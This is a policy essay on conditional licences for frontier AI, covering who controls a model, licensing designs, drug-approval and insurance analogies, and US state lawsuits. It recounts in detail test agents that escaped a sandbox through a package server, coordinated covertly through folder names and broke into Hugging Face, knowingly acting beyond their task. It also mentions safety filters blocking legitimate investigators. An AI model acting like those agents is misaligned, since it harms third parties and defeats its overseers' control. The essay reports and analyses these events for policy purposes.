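# Conditional Licences for Frontier AI and the Public Duty to Protect Users and Third Parties

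## Frontier models, their users, and the people they can harm

A conditional licence for frontier AI is a public authority's permission to release an advanced AI model. The company that built the model can get and keep the licence only if it meets stated conditions for protecting people. The idea rests on the claim that a company may release a powerful model as long as it protects the people who use it and the people it affects, and that somebody else may step in if the company fails. Whether this claim is sound depends first on who controls a model and whom it can harm.

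### Who controls a model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so laws usually identify these models by the computing power used to train them. The developer is the company that trains the model and decides whether and how to release it. Training produces a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing hardware can run the model.

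Before release, the developer keeps the weights to itself. Internal use means any use of the model within the company, such as testing it, doing research with it or having it write software. The company's staff choose the machines, tools and safeguards, and outsiders may not know that the model exists.

Deployment means making the model available to people outside the developer. Usually the weights stay on servers that the developer runs or rents, and users send requests through an app or a programming interface. The developer can therefore still filter requests, change the model, cut off a customer or withdraw the model after deployment.

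An open-weight release gives up that control. Once the developer publishes the weights, anyone can download them and load them on other infrastructure, as Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026) explains. The developer may attach terms of use, but it cannot enforce them by cutting off access, and it cannot recall the copies.

In July 2026, Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing models and datasets, was investigating a break-in on its own systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff first tried to analyse the attacker's commands with frontier models hosted by other companies, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on the company's own machines, where no provider could block their requests, and an attacker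 who downloads an open-weight model can do the same.

### Users and third parties

A user is a person or organisation that chooses to use a model and accepts its terms. Users can read warnings, complain to the provider, and stop using the model. A third party is a person or organisation that has not agreed to the model's use but can be harmed by it. Third parties cannot protect themselves by closing an account, and some learn that a model was involved only after the damage, or never.

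State lawsuits against OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, allege harm to both users and third parties. *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that at least eight US states had sued the company by November 2026. The states allege that ChatGPT coached some users to kill themselves. They also allege that it coached users to hurt or kill other people, who may never have used ChatGPT themselves. No court has yet upheld these allegations. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving the model.

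The states also contend that the chatbots prey on teenagers and vulnerable people. If the states are right, a user's acceptance of the terms sometimes counts for little as consent, and the people who most need to stop are the least able to. Still, a user has at least dealt with the provider, while a third party depends entirely on what others do.

Whether an organisation is a user or a third party depends on the particular use of a model, so the same organisation can be both. Hugging Face was a third party in the break-in and a user when it sent its log files to the hosted models.

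### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. The models ran as agents, with tools that let them carry out long series of actions on a computer without a person directing each step. In each exercise an agent had to break into a piece of software through a specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string of data. To measure the full extent of the models' hacking ability, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally stop them from pursuing dangerous cyber activity and relied on isolation instead. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a sealed-off virtual computer, with no direct access to the internet. The agents could, however, install software packages through Artifactory, a package server that OpenAI ran inside its research network, and they escaped through this server.

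The exercises were part of the problem. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), no OpenAI model had ever answered 198 of them correctly, and some were impossible because of unintended faults in the benchmark. Agents stuck on such tasks rarely gave up. On July 8, some of them found that they could leave messages for one another in the names of folders on the package server. They used these messages to share discoveries and divide up work, and they exploited a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet.

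On July 10 an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. The next day agents used the credentials and flaws in how Hugging Face processed datasets to run their own commands on its servers. By July 13, according to OpenAI's technical report, they had executed code on 41 production machines, gained administrator-level access to a cluster of servers and downloaded four private code repositories. In some of the logged reasoning, agents noted that the attack was probably outside the scope of their task. One wrote "This is arguably unauthorized" and then weighed the risk against the goal.

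METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the best figures for the number of agents. METR is a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices and found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board, exchanging over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

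METR acknowledged weaknesses in these estimates. Its researchers had more than a thousand very long transcripts to analyse and gave much of that work to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. A small part of the activity was missing from their data. OpenAI also set the dates that the inquiry could cover and could redact non-public information, although METR stated that, except where its report noted otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. Both companies have described the break-in, so these limitations do not cast doubt on whether it happened.

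The agents' motive is less settled. In its first statement, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) said that the models had gone after the test solutions in Hugging Face's database. METR's researchers think the agents attacked mainly to find out how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flags, but they believed that the scorer would also check whether an agent had obtained its flag in the intended way. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so breaking into another company's systems did not improve the agents' scores.

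The main victim was Hugging Face, which had to rebuild compromised machines and replace credentials. The agents also copied private data. The damage to its customers seems to have been narrow. According to the company's technical timeline, which the security writer Bruce Schneier quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets. The agents also took over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing service, and used it as a base for the attack. According to OpenAI, they also entered four accounts on four other services, using credentials already exposed on the internet.

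Hugging Face had not agreed to be a target in OpenAI's tests. OpenAI was one of its customers, but selling a service to a developer does not imply such consent.

### Who found out, and when

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, published a notice on July 16 and reported the matter to law enforcement. It did not yet know whose agents they were and considered only two explanations, that someone had bypassed a hosted model's safeguards or had used an unrestricted open-weight model. The agents actually came from a developer's internal test.

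OpenAI had seen warning signs weeks before the Hugging Face breach. In late May an internal team noticed agents leaving messages on the package server and reaching the internet against the rules. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run that was using the server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On July 5, after the server had failed, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the server offline, closed the known gaps and resumed the cyber tests two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed these signs and failed to act on them. That is fair, though OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not understand the significance of the message board.

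On July 17, after Hugging Face's notice, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. Two days later, another alert led OpenAI staff to the agents' activity inside OpenAI's network. On July 20, they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials and had found the name of OpenAI's package server in its own investigation. OpenAI publicly disclosed its role on July 21, eight days after the intrusion ended. A third party may therefore detect an attack but still need the developer's records to identify what attacked it.

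The model mainly responsible for the harm had also not been deployed. It was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release and that only a small number of its staff used. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes the model as "released", which does not fit OpenAI's account. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells commercially, played a smaller part in the attack, but the copies involved were running in internal tests with reduced safeguards, and no customer had started them. A rule that applied only when a developer asked to release a model would not have covered the prototype.

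### Who must protect, and who steps in

The question is whether a developer's freedom to release a frontier model can be conditional on the developer protecting users and third parties, and who should act when it does not. One answer is that the developer is responsible first, the state steps in if the developer fails, and other states or international bodies step in if the state fails.

The developer comes first because it has the most direct control. Hugging Face could defend its own servers, but only OpenAI could end the tests. OpenAI concluded that the safeguards it uses on deployed products would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe. If the company's judgement is correct, it had the means of protection and left them switched off for the test. Even a developer's control has gaps. OpenAI reported that all work with the prototype's model family had been shut down by July 23, but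 six days later it found one more version still in use.

The second tier came into play on November 16, when California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he alleges the company failed to secure and monitor its tests, which made it a public nuisance and broke the state's unfair competition law. He wants a court to order changes in how the company works. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified.

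According to the complaint, as summarised in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times, but it had made only 27 cases public. No court has tested the claim, and it does not mean that there were 80 successful attacks. If the claim is true, a state that relied on the company's public disclosures would have known of about a third of the cases. The suit came four months after the break-in. A licence would let the state set conditions before such an incident, provided that the conditions covered internal testing.

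The third tier matters because a model can do harm in countries that have no authority over its developer. California's complaint mentions alleged incidents involving Australian government websites. Schneier asks readers to imagine that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had belonged to a Chinese company, and predicts an international crisis. That prediction is a guess, but a government whose people are harmed may have to rely on another government to restrain the developer.

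Each step from one tier to the next also requires someone to decide that the previous protector has failed. On June 27, OpenAI staff made that judgement, and they let the test continue. A state that wants to judge for itself needs information from inside the company, and another state needs the same information but is even further from its source.

The three tiers resemble sovereignty as responsibility, the doctrine that a state's claim to be free from outside interference depends on its protecting its own population. The doctrine has to be set out before anyone can judge whether reasoning designed for states also holds for companies.

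## What makes a licence conditional

A licence is permission from an authority to do something the law otherwise forbids. Someone who drives without a licence breaks the law even if they drive well. Similarly, if deploying frontier AI required a licence, a developer who deployed a model without one would break the law whether or not the model was dangerous.

The developer must show that it meets the licence's conditions. If its evidence is inconclusive, it cannot deploy the model. Nor can it deploy while the authority is still deciding, unless the statute treats silence as approval.

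A licensing system lets developers apply for permission, which a ban does not. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes a US bill that contains both. The bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would permanently prohibit systems that exceed human cognitive ability and require federal approval before anyone deployed other advanced systems. It would also pause the most advanced development until a new federal department had written safety rules. The newspaper considered the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Democrats have since won majorities in both houses, as Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), but President Trump has resisted federal oversight of AI.

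### Who must prove what, and when

Governments can also control a risky technology through registration, notification, certification, liability or a power to stop it. These differ from a licence in who has to prove something and when.

| Legal form | What the developer must do | Who must prove what | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Put its name or model on an official list | The developer proves who it is and what it runs | At the start |
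| Notification | Tell the authority about a step, such as a release | The developer supplies facts, and the authority needs a reason to object | Before or after the step |
| Certification | Get an assessor's statement that it meets a standard | The developer satisfies the assessor | Usually before release |
| Liability | Pay for harm it has caused | The injured person proves the harm, its cause and often the developer's fault | After the harm |
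| Stop power | Obey an order to suspend or restrict a model | The authority proves the danger described in the statute | When the danger appears |
| Licence | Wait for permission | The developer proves that it meets the conditions | Before the step, and for as long as the licence lasts |

A scheme's name is a poor guide to its form, which depends on whether the activity is unlawful until an official approves it. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) describes licensing as a duty to register with a government body that then imposes rules on training and deployment. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper co-written by staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, cites a similar case from biology. People in the United States who hold certain dangerous germs and toxins must "register", but they must also follow handling rules, undergo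 security assessments and admit inspectors.

By that measure, the United States has a voluntary form of notification. According to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an executive order of June 2026 created a process for developers to share models with the government before release. Developers that do not take part need no permission to release their models. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill that also contains a stop power, would license the independent organisations that assess developers rather than the developers themselves, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

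A stop power and a licence can both keep a model off the market, but they have opposite effects when the evidence is weak. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has drafted a federal bill. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that the Department of Commerce could block a model only by asking a federal judge to halt it. If the department's evidence were too weak, the company could proceed. Under a licence, the company would have to provide the evidence, and wait if it was too weak.

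Senate negotiators have discussed a middle option, according to Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a reprinted Reuters report. Under it, the commerce secretary could ask a developer to prove that it was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and the developer would carry the burden of proof only once asked.

To recall a model, a regulator must first notice the danger and then justify its order, and the model stays in use until the regulator acts. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for approving frontier models, plays down the difference between stopping a model and licensing it. It overstates what a recall can do when it argues that a regulator able to force recalls controls release decisions in practice, and is therefore effectively an approval regulator.

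### Conditions before and after release

Conditions that apply before release usually concern risk assessment, outside testing and the security of the weights. The results need not lead to a plain yes or no. Anderljung and colleagues sketched four outcomes:

- If a severe risk is extremely unlikely, the model needs no special restrictions.
- If testers find no severe risk but remain uncertain, the developer limits who can receive the weights and watches the model closely, perhaps for 12 months.
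- If some uses are dangerous and others safe, the developer checks its customers' identities and blocks the dangerous uses.
- If a severe risk remains that nobody can reduce with enough confidence, the developer does not deploy the model.

Other conditions continue after release, because a deployed model can become more dangerous without any change to its weights. Millions of users try things that testers did not, and people find ways to get more out of the model with better prompts or added tools. Anderljung and colleagues therefore suggested repeating a lighter version of the risk assessment, for example every three months. Smith would also have developers monitor a deployed model's inputs and outputs.

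A developer could lose its licence because it broke a condition, because it obtained the licence with false test results, or because new evidence showed that the model was more dangerous than anyone had thought. In the last case the developer may have done everything right, so a suspension makes more sense than a punishment. In early 2024 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded Boeing's 737-9 MAX aircraft pending inspections, and *Certified Safe* proposes a similar power for an AI regulator. Sanders and Casar's US bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, goes much further for deliberate violations. It proposes up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies that try to get round its bans.

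Suspension cannot reach the copies of an open-weight model, so almost everything there depends on what the authority demanded before release.

Conditions can also be broad or specific. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) contrast a principle such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure" with a rule that prescribes a particular test. Rules are easier to enforce but go out of date and encourage box-ticking. They recommend starting mostly with principles, under close oversight, and adding rules as knowledge improves. In a licensing system, however, a developer facing a broad principle cannot be sure what evidence will win approval.

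### Licensing the company, the training run or the release

A company licence, like a bank's, depends on the quality of the organisation, including its security, internal controls and record. The company can release models without a new application for each one, but officials learn less about each model. Withdrawing the licence would also halt the company's other models, so officials may hesitate to do it over one bad release.

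A licence for each release lets officials examine the finished model, but it may come too late. Anderljung and colleagues pointed out that thieves can steal a model before release, that companies use models internally first, and that some models never reach the public. OpenAI's research prototype, for example, was never released to the public.

A training licence comes early enough to cover internal use, but officials then have only plans and forecasts to judge. Anderljung and colleagues compared it with the special certificate that experimental aircraft need before test flights in the United States. They thought licensing was justified only for the highest-risk activities, and warned that it could overburden developers of the AI systems of 2023. They were judging much weaker models than those of 2026.

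*Certified Safe* combines both gates in a process modelled on the FAA's approval of new aircraft designs:

1. A developer that plans to use more than 10²⁶ operations (single arithmetic steps) to train a model reports this to the regulator.
2. The regulator must authorise the training. It looks at the planned model, the timetable, the capabilities the developer expects and the security measures.
3. During training, the regulator lists the requirements for release, and the developer plans experiments to demonstrate each one.
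4. The developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
5. If they are satisfactory, the regulator states how the developer may deploy the model and which safety measures must continue.

The threshold excluded every model that existed in 2024, but the regulator could also call in a smaller model with unusual features. *Certified Safe* acknowledges that a company could still evade the process by secretly running a model for its own purposes or by releasing a different model from the one that passed.

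*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by the campaign group ControlAI, divides the permissions differently. It proposes a training licence for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in *Certified Safe*. Data centres would need a compute licence if they could perform more than 10¹⁷ operations per second. A data centre running at that speed would take just over three years to reach the training threshold, so the compute licence would cover facilities far too small to train a frontier model quickly. Developers who build on a licensed model would need an application licence, which would be granted automatically if they add no significant capability.

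The ControlAI plan has no separate licence for releasing the original model. It relies on the training licence and on prohibitions that apply even below the thresholds. One of these forbids systems that can escape their designated environment, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. A developer that breaks a prohibition could lose its licences, and the regulator could delete its systems.

Smith uses Microsoft and OpenAI to show how separate licences could work together. Microsoft would need a licence for its data centres, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to deploy it. Alternatively, a law could require only a deployment licence but make it depend on how the developer had trained the model. This condition would influence training only if the developer wanted to release the model.

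### Mandatory testing and filing

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill by U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, comes close to requiring a licence, but no official would decide whether to grant one. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy for systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over materials such as code, training data and weights. Nobody could deploy such a system without complying, and violators would face fines of at least $1 million a day.

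Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* is broadly right that the bill would force developers to submit their models for testing before they reach the market, but the models would not have to pass. The department would send the developer a report on the risks it had found, and a developer that had cooperated fully could then lawfully release the model, however serious those risks were.

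The duty to join the programme is wider than the restriction on deployment. The bill defines deployment as giving access outside the developer's custody, so internal use does not count. But a company can become a covered developer by taking steps to start a training run, and it must then join the programme whether or not it plans a release. A company with a purely internal prototype might still argue that it was exempt, because the definition refers to systems "for use in interstate or foreign commerce".

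Licensing could follow later, because the department would have to send Congress a plan within 360 days of enactment recommending, among other things, licensing requirements. As of June 2026, LegisLetter's tracking page, *S. 2938*, showed no progress on the bill since its referral to a committee in September 2025. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

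China's filing system for generative AI has worked more like a licence than a notification. Interim measures from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, took effect on August 15, 2023, and apply to generative AI services for the public in mainland China. If a service can shape public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the regulator. By 2025, the practice was for officials to review the provider's documents and test the model before accepting the filing, and for providers to wait for that acceptance before launching. A service that only called on a model already on file could use a shorter registration.

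The Chinese system also has pass marks. A 2024 technical standard required a model to refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. The standard focuses on content, including political content, so a model could meet it and still be able to break into other people's servers. The measures do not cover models that a company keeps to itself.

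### The comparison with drug approval

Supporters of AI licences often point to drug approval. In 1937 the American company S.E. Massengill sold a liquid version of a common drug for throat infections after checking its flavour, appearance and smell, but nobody had tested whether it was toxic. It contained a poison used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died, as *Certified Safe* recounts.

A 1938 law required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had 60 days to object, and if it did nothing, the drug could go on sale. This was closer to notification with a veto than to a full licence. Then thalidomide, a sedative, caused birth defects, mostly outside the United States. Amendments in 1962 gave the agency 180 days and required both proof that a drug worked and the agency's approval before sale. Today companies run several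 rounds of clinical trials before they apply, and the agency then takes 6 to 10 months to decide.

AI developers could likewise test before selling, but drug testing itself is harder to copy. A drug company applies to sell a drug for particular uses, and its trials measure how patients fare when they take it for those uses. A general-purpose model has no set list of uses to test. *Certified Safe* counts writing a complete set of requirements, and finding experiments that can show each one is met, among the main obstacles to its own scheme.

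The people at risk also differ. A drug mostly harms the people who take it or, as with thalidomide, their children, and patients in a trial have agreed to take part. The agents OpenAI was testing harmed Hugging Face, which had not agreed to take part in the test.

The FDA also considers a drug's benefits, whereas AI licensing proposals would mostly require proof of safety. Anderljung and colleagues do say that a deployment decision should take the benefits into account. If a model had no benefits, an authority would have no reason to accept any risk from it.

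### Liability or a licence

A government could instead let developers decide whether to release their models, and make developers pay for any harm the models cause. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists two US bills of this kind, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, which would make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking incidents. Developers who expect to pay for harm have a reason to prevent it, and officials don't have to understand the model in advance.

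The economist Steven Shavell set out the limits of relying on liability in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). A company cannot pay more than it owns. If a company with $10 billion risks causing $50 billion of harm, the threat of a lawsuit affects its decisions as if the harm were only $10 billion, so the company will take too little care. A safety rule that applies before any harm occurs does not depend on how much the company can pay.

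Shavell's second reason for prior regulation is that a company may never face a lawsuit. Victims may not know who harmed them, as Hugging Face did not at first, or each may have lost too little to sue.

Two other considerations in Shavell's analysis favour liability. Companies usually know more about their products than regulators do. Courts deal only with cases where someone claims harm, while a licensing authority has to examine harmless products too.

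For frontier AI, the argument about knowledge is harder to answer. Schuett and colleagues accept that regulators have limited expertise and information, and that developers are best placed to improve safety practices. They also assume that regulators are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules. If so, a licence that requires the developer to present its case suits a regulator's abilities fairly well. But it offers weak protection if officials cannot tell when the developer has left something out. *Certified Safe* also lists fraudulent test data as an enforcement problem.

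Compulsory insurance could increase the money available to victims, but only up to the policy limit. A government can also combine approaches. Hawley sponsors both the testing bill and the AI Agent Accountability Act. Victims could still sue a licensed developer unless the law protected it.

### A licensing decision in numbers

All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose that a model would bring benefits worth $200 million a month for 12 months, until a better model replaced it. If the developer released it today, it would have a probability *p* of causing a disaster costing $50 billion. The authority could approve the release now, refuse it, or delay it for three months of testing and repairs, which would remove 75% of the risk. The delay would cost $600 million in lost benefits, because the replacement would still arrive on the same date.

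In millions of dollars, the expected value of each choice is:

- Approve now: 2,400 − 50,000*p*
- Delay: 1,800 − 12,500*p*
- Refuse: 0

| Probability of disaster without testing | Approve now | Delay | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | **+1,900** | +1,675 | 0 |
| 5% | −100 | **+1,175** | 0 |
| 20% | −7,600 | −700 | **0** |

Immediate approval is best if the probability of disaster is below 1.6%. Delay is best between 1.6% and 14.4%, and refusal above that. If the disaster would cost ten times as much, these limits fall to 0.16% and 1.44%.

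Here, a three-month delay uses up a quarter of the model's useful life, so it is worthwhile only if the test removes more than a quarter of the risk. Otherwise, either immediate approval or refusal is always at least as good. A six-month review, the shortest in the FDA's usual range, would have to remove more than half the risk.

The same numbers illustrate Shavell's argument. Suppose the company would receive all the benefits but could pay at most $10 billion for the disaster. It would prefer immediate release at any probability of disaster below 8%, although delay is better for society above 1.6%. Between these two probabilities, liability alone would lead the company to release too early.

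A test can also help by showing officials which models to refuse, even if it doesn't make the models safer. Suppose that nine models in ten carry a 0.5% chance of disaster and the tenth carries a 40% chance, and nobody can tell them apart without a test. Approving one immediately is worth $175 million on average. If a three-month test always identified the dangerous model, officials could refuse it and approve the others, and the average value would rise to $1,395 million. If the test missed half of the dangerous models, the average value would be $485 million.

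These calculations leave out who gains and who loses, so a dollar of benefit to users cancels a dollar of harm to third parties, who never agreed to the exchange.

They also depend on a probability that nobody knows well. Smith says the science of AI evaluation is in its infancy, and notes that even leading developers discover new capabilities and safety problems after deployment. In the example, an expert who put the probability at 1% per release would approve the model, and one who put it at 3% would delay it. Past experience could hardly settle their disagreement. Even after a hundred similar releases without a disaster, 3% would still be plausible, because at that rate such a run would happen about one time in twenty.

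The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is this thin. A licence would require the developer to show that the risk was low enough before releasing the model, whereas a stop power would let the developer release it at once and leave the authority to show that the risk was too high.

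## Licence conditions for users and for third parties

To get a licence, a developer would have to prove different things depending on whom each condition protects. Information can partly protect users. An adult who knows that a chatbot often gets drug doses wrong can ask a pharmacist instead. But a clearer warning on ChatGPT's sign-up page would not have protected Hugging Face. Conditions for third parties therefore have to make the model less likely to harm strangers and ensure that someone can compensate anyone it does harm.

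### Conditions for users

Warnings are the cheapest and weakest condition. They help only people who read them, believe them and can act on them, and a teenager in a crisis may do none of that. For minors, a licence would have to rely more on product design, through age checks, parental consent and a chatbot with tighter limits. Age checks would also burden adults, because a company cannot identify children without checking everyone's age.

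Limits on manipulation are harder to write, although compliance with a ban on pretending to be human is fairly easy to test. In June 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) introduced RealityTest, which measures whether AI systems disclose what they are when users ask, in five languages and in both text and speech. An authority could set a pass mark for such a test. Flattery is harder to test. AISI also found that the wording of a user's message affects how readily a model tells people what they want to hear, so a model could pass with the examiner's wording and still flatter users who phrase things differently.

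Users also need redress when a protection fails. A licence could require a complaints process with deadlines and forbid terms of use that stop injured users from going to court. The process should also cover users whom a safeguard wrongly blocks. A quick appeal to a human reviewer might have helped Hugging Face's staff when hosted models refused their requests.

### Florida's case against OpenAI

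Florida has asked a court for several of these conditions. On June 1, 2026, its attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. He accuses them of marketing ChatGPT to the public, including children, while concealing its dangers. The suit followed a review of ChatGPT logs belonging to the man accused of killing two people at Florida State University in 2025. Uthmeier makes ten claims and seeks damages and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

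On September 28 Uthmeier went further and asked for a temporary injunction, an order that would bind OpenAI while the case continues. As WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) reports, it would forbid the company from:

- developing any AI model without independent third-party safeguards and approval
- offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida
- collecting data from children under 13 in Florida without written notice
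- misrepresenting how safe, reliable and accurate ChatGPT is, or failing to warn users
- claiming that ChatGPT has human attributes it lacks
- letting ChatGPT prolong conversations to keep users engaged

The last five orders mainly protect users. The first would also protect third parties. It resembles a training licence, except that a judge would impose it on a single company.

OpenAI tried to move the case to federal court, but a federal judge sent it back in September. According to Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI*, the state argues that it needs to show only a "clear legal right" to the order, which it can do by showing that it will probably win. The same article casts doubt on whether a Florida order could control development elsewhere, because the consumer law behind the request refers to injunctions effective "throughout the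 state". That seems a serious obstacle to the first order but much less of one to the other five.

OpenAI replied that it had already paused training of its most capable models and that rules should apply to the whole industry. The argument about rules is reasonable, because an order against one company would leave its competitors free to do the same things. The pause is a weaker answer, since the company can end it whenever it is satisfied with its own safeguards. The judge had not ruled when FOX 13 published *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*, and Hindustan Times' October article *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech* mentions no ruling.

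### Conditions for third parties

A model can harm third parties because a malicious person uses it or because it does something nobody authorised. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, on the safeguards for its GPT-6 Astra model, names both dangers and says the company must guard against them during development as well as before deployment. Theft makes both dangers worse, because a thief can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI introduced stricter isolation for Astra, encrypted the saved copies of the model and monitored sessions in which it used tools. OpenAI chose these measures voluntarily, but a licence could make them compulsory and let inspectors check them.

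Limits on help with cyberattacks matter more as models improve. On December 1, 2026, AISI published results from a test on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a median cost per run of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

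AISI disabled the models' safeguards for the test, no security team was defending the network, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The result therefore does not show that a customer could do the same with the released product, but it does show how much depends on the safeguards between the customer and the model. OpenAI told reporters that it had released GPT-6.2 Astra with stricter protections against high-risk cyber requests and that wider access required extra vetting, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*.

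Safeguards of this kind have improved, but not enough for an authority to rely on them alone. In December 2025, the UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology said in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that AISI's testers needed several hours to find a general way round a model's safety rules, up from minutes one generation earlier. They could still bypass every system they tested. For help with biological or chemical weapons, where a single success could kill many people, a licence might also require identity checks on customers or the removal of dangerous material from the training data.

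Monitoring and incident reporting deal with what these limits fail to prevent. Australia's prime minister confirmed in September that an OpenAI agent had broken into a portal for statistics from Medicare, the country's public health insurer, and opened non-public files. Tom's Hardware notes that OpenAI published six reports on misbehaving models that month, none of them about the Australian case. It also says that OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of incidents. An authority could not read that many reports properly, and many of the incidents are probably trivial, so a licence needs to define what developers must report. One workable rule would require them to report any unauthorised access to a system outside the company to both the authority and the victim within a few days.

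### Insurance and compensation

Injured third parties may find that no one owes them anything. Victims and families from the Florida State University shooting have sued OpenAI. According to *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026), the company answered that chatbots are not liable when criminals misuse factual information and that ChatGPT is not legally a product. The plaintiffs amended their claims, and *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported on November 25 that OpenAI had asked the court to dismiss those too.

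Liability insurance normally pays only when the insured company is legally liable, so if OpenAI's argument succeeds, a licence that required only insurance would give people in that position nothing. A compensation fund financed by every licensed developer could pay them without a finding of fault. An opinion article in Common Dreams proposes that a federal licence require both insurance and compensation funds, "scaled to plausible harms".

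US space-launch licences show how an authority can turn such a phrase into a figure. Before a launch, the FAA calculates the maximum probable loss, which for third parties means the largest loss with at least a 1 in 10 million chance of happening. The launch company must buy insurance for that amount or show that it can pay in some other way, up to a legal cap of $500 million. For claims above the insured amount, the government may pay up to a further ceiling if Congress votes the money. Congress has renewed this arrangement several times since 1988.

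An AI authority could use the same method. Suppose that it estimated the following losses to third parties from one model over a year (all the figures are invented):

| Size of loss | Chance of a loss at least this large |
|---|---|
| $100 million | 1 in 100 |
| $2 billion | 1 in 1,000 |
| $50 billion | 1 in 100,000 |

If the authority chose a threshold of 1 in 1,000, the developer would need $2 billion of cover. At 1 in 100,000 it would need $50 billion, which insurers might well refuse to sell. A $500 million cap like the one for rockets would leave three-quarters of the $2 billion loss uncovered.

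Choosing the threshold is a political decision about how much risk strangers should bear. Estimating the chance of a loss is much harder for AI than for rocket launches. The FAA knows a rocket's planned path, how its debris would fall and how many people live underneath. Nobody has comparable data for a model that millions of people use in different ways, and one fault could hurt many of them at once. If the real chance of the $50 billion loss were 1 in 1,000, the developer in the example would have bought a twenty-fifth of the cover it needed.

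The Common Dreams article also points out that insurance, bonds and compensation funds all depend on somebody being able to pay for the harm afterwards. Money can rebuild servers and support bereaved families, but it cannot make up for a catastrophe that destroys the institutions that would pay. For the worst risks, requiring insurance therefore cannot replace refusing a licence.

### Harm during internal testing

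A deployment licence would not have covered the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. In a similar case, Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during its cyber tests, after a configuration mistake left a contractor's test environment connected to the internet.

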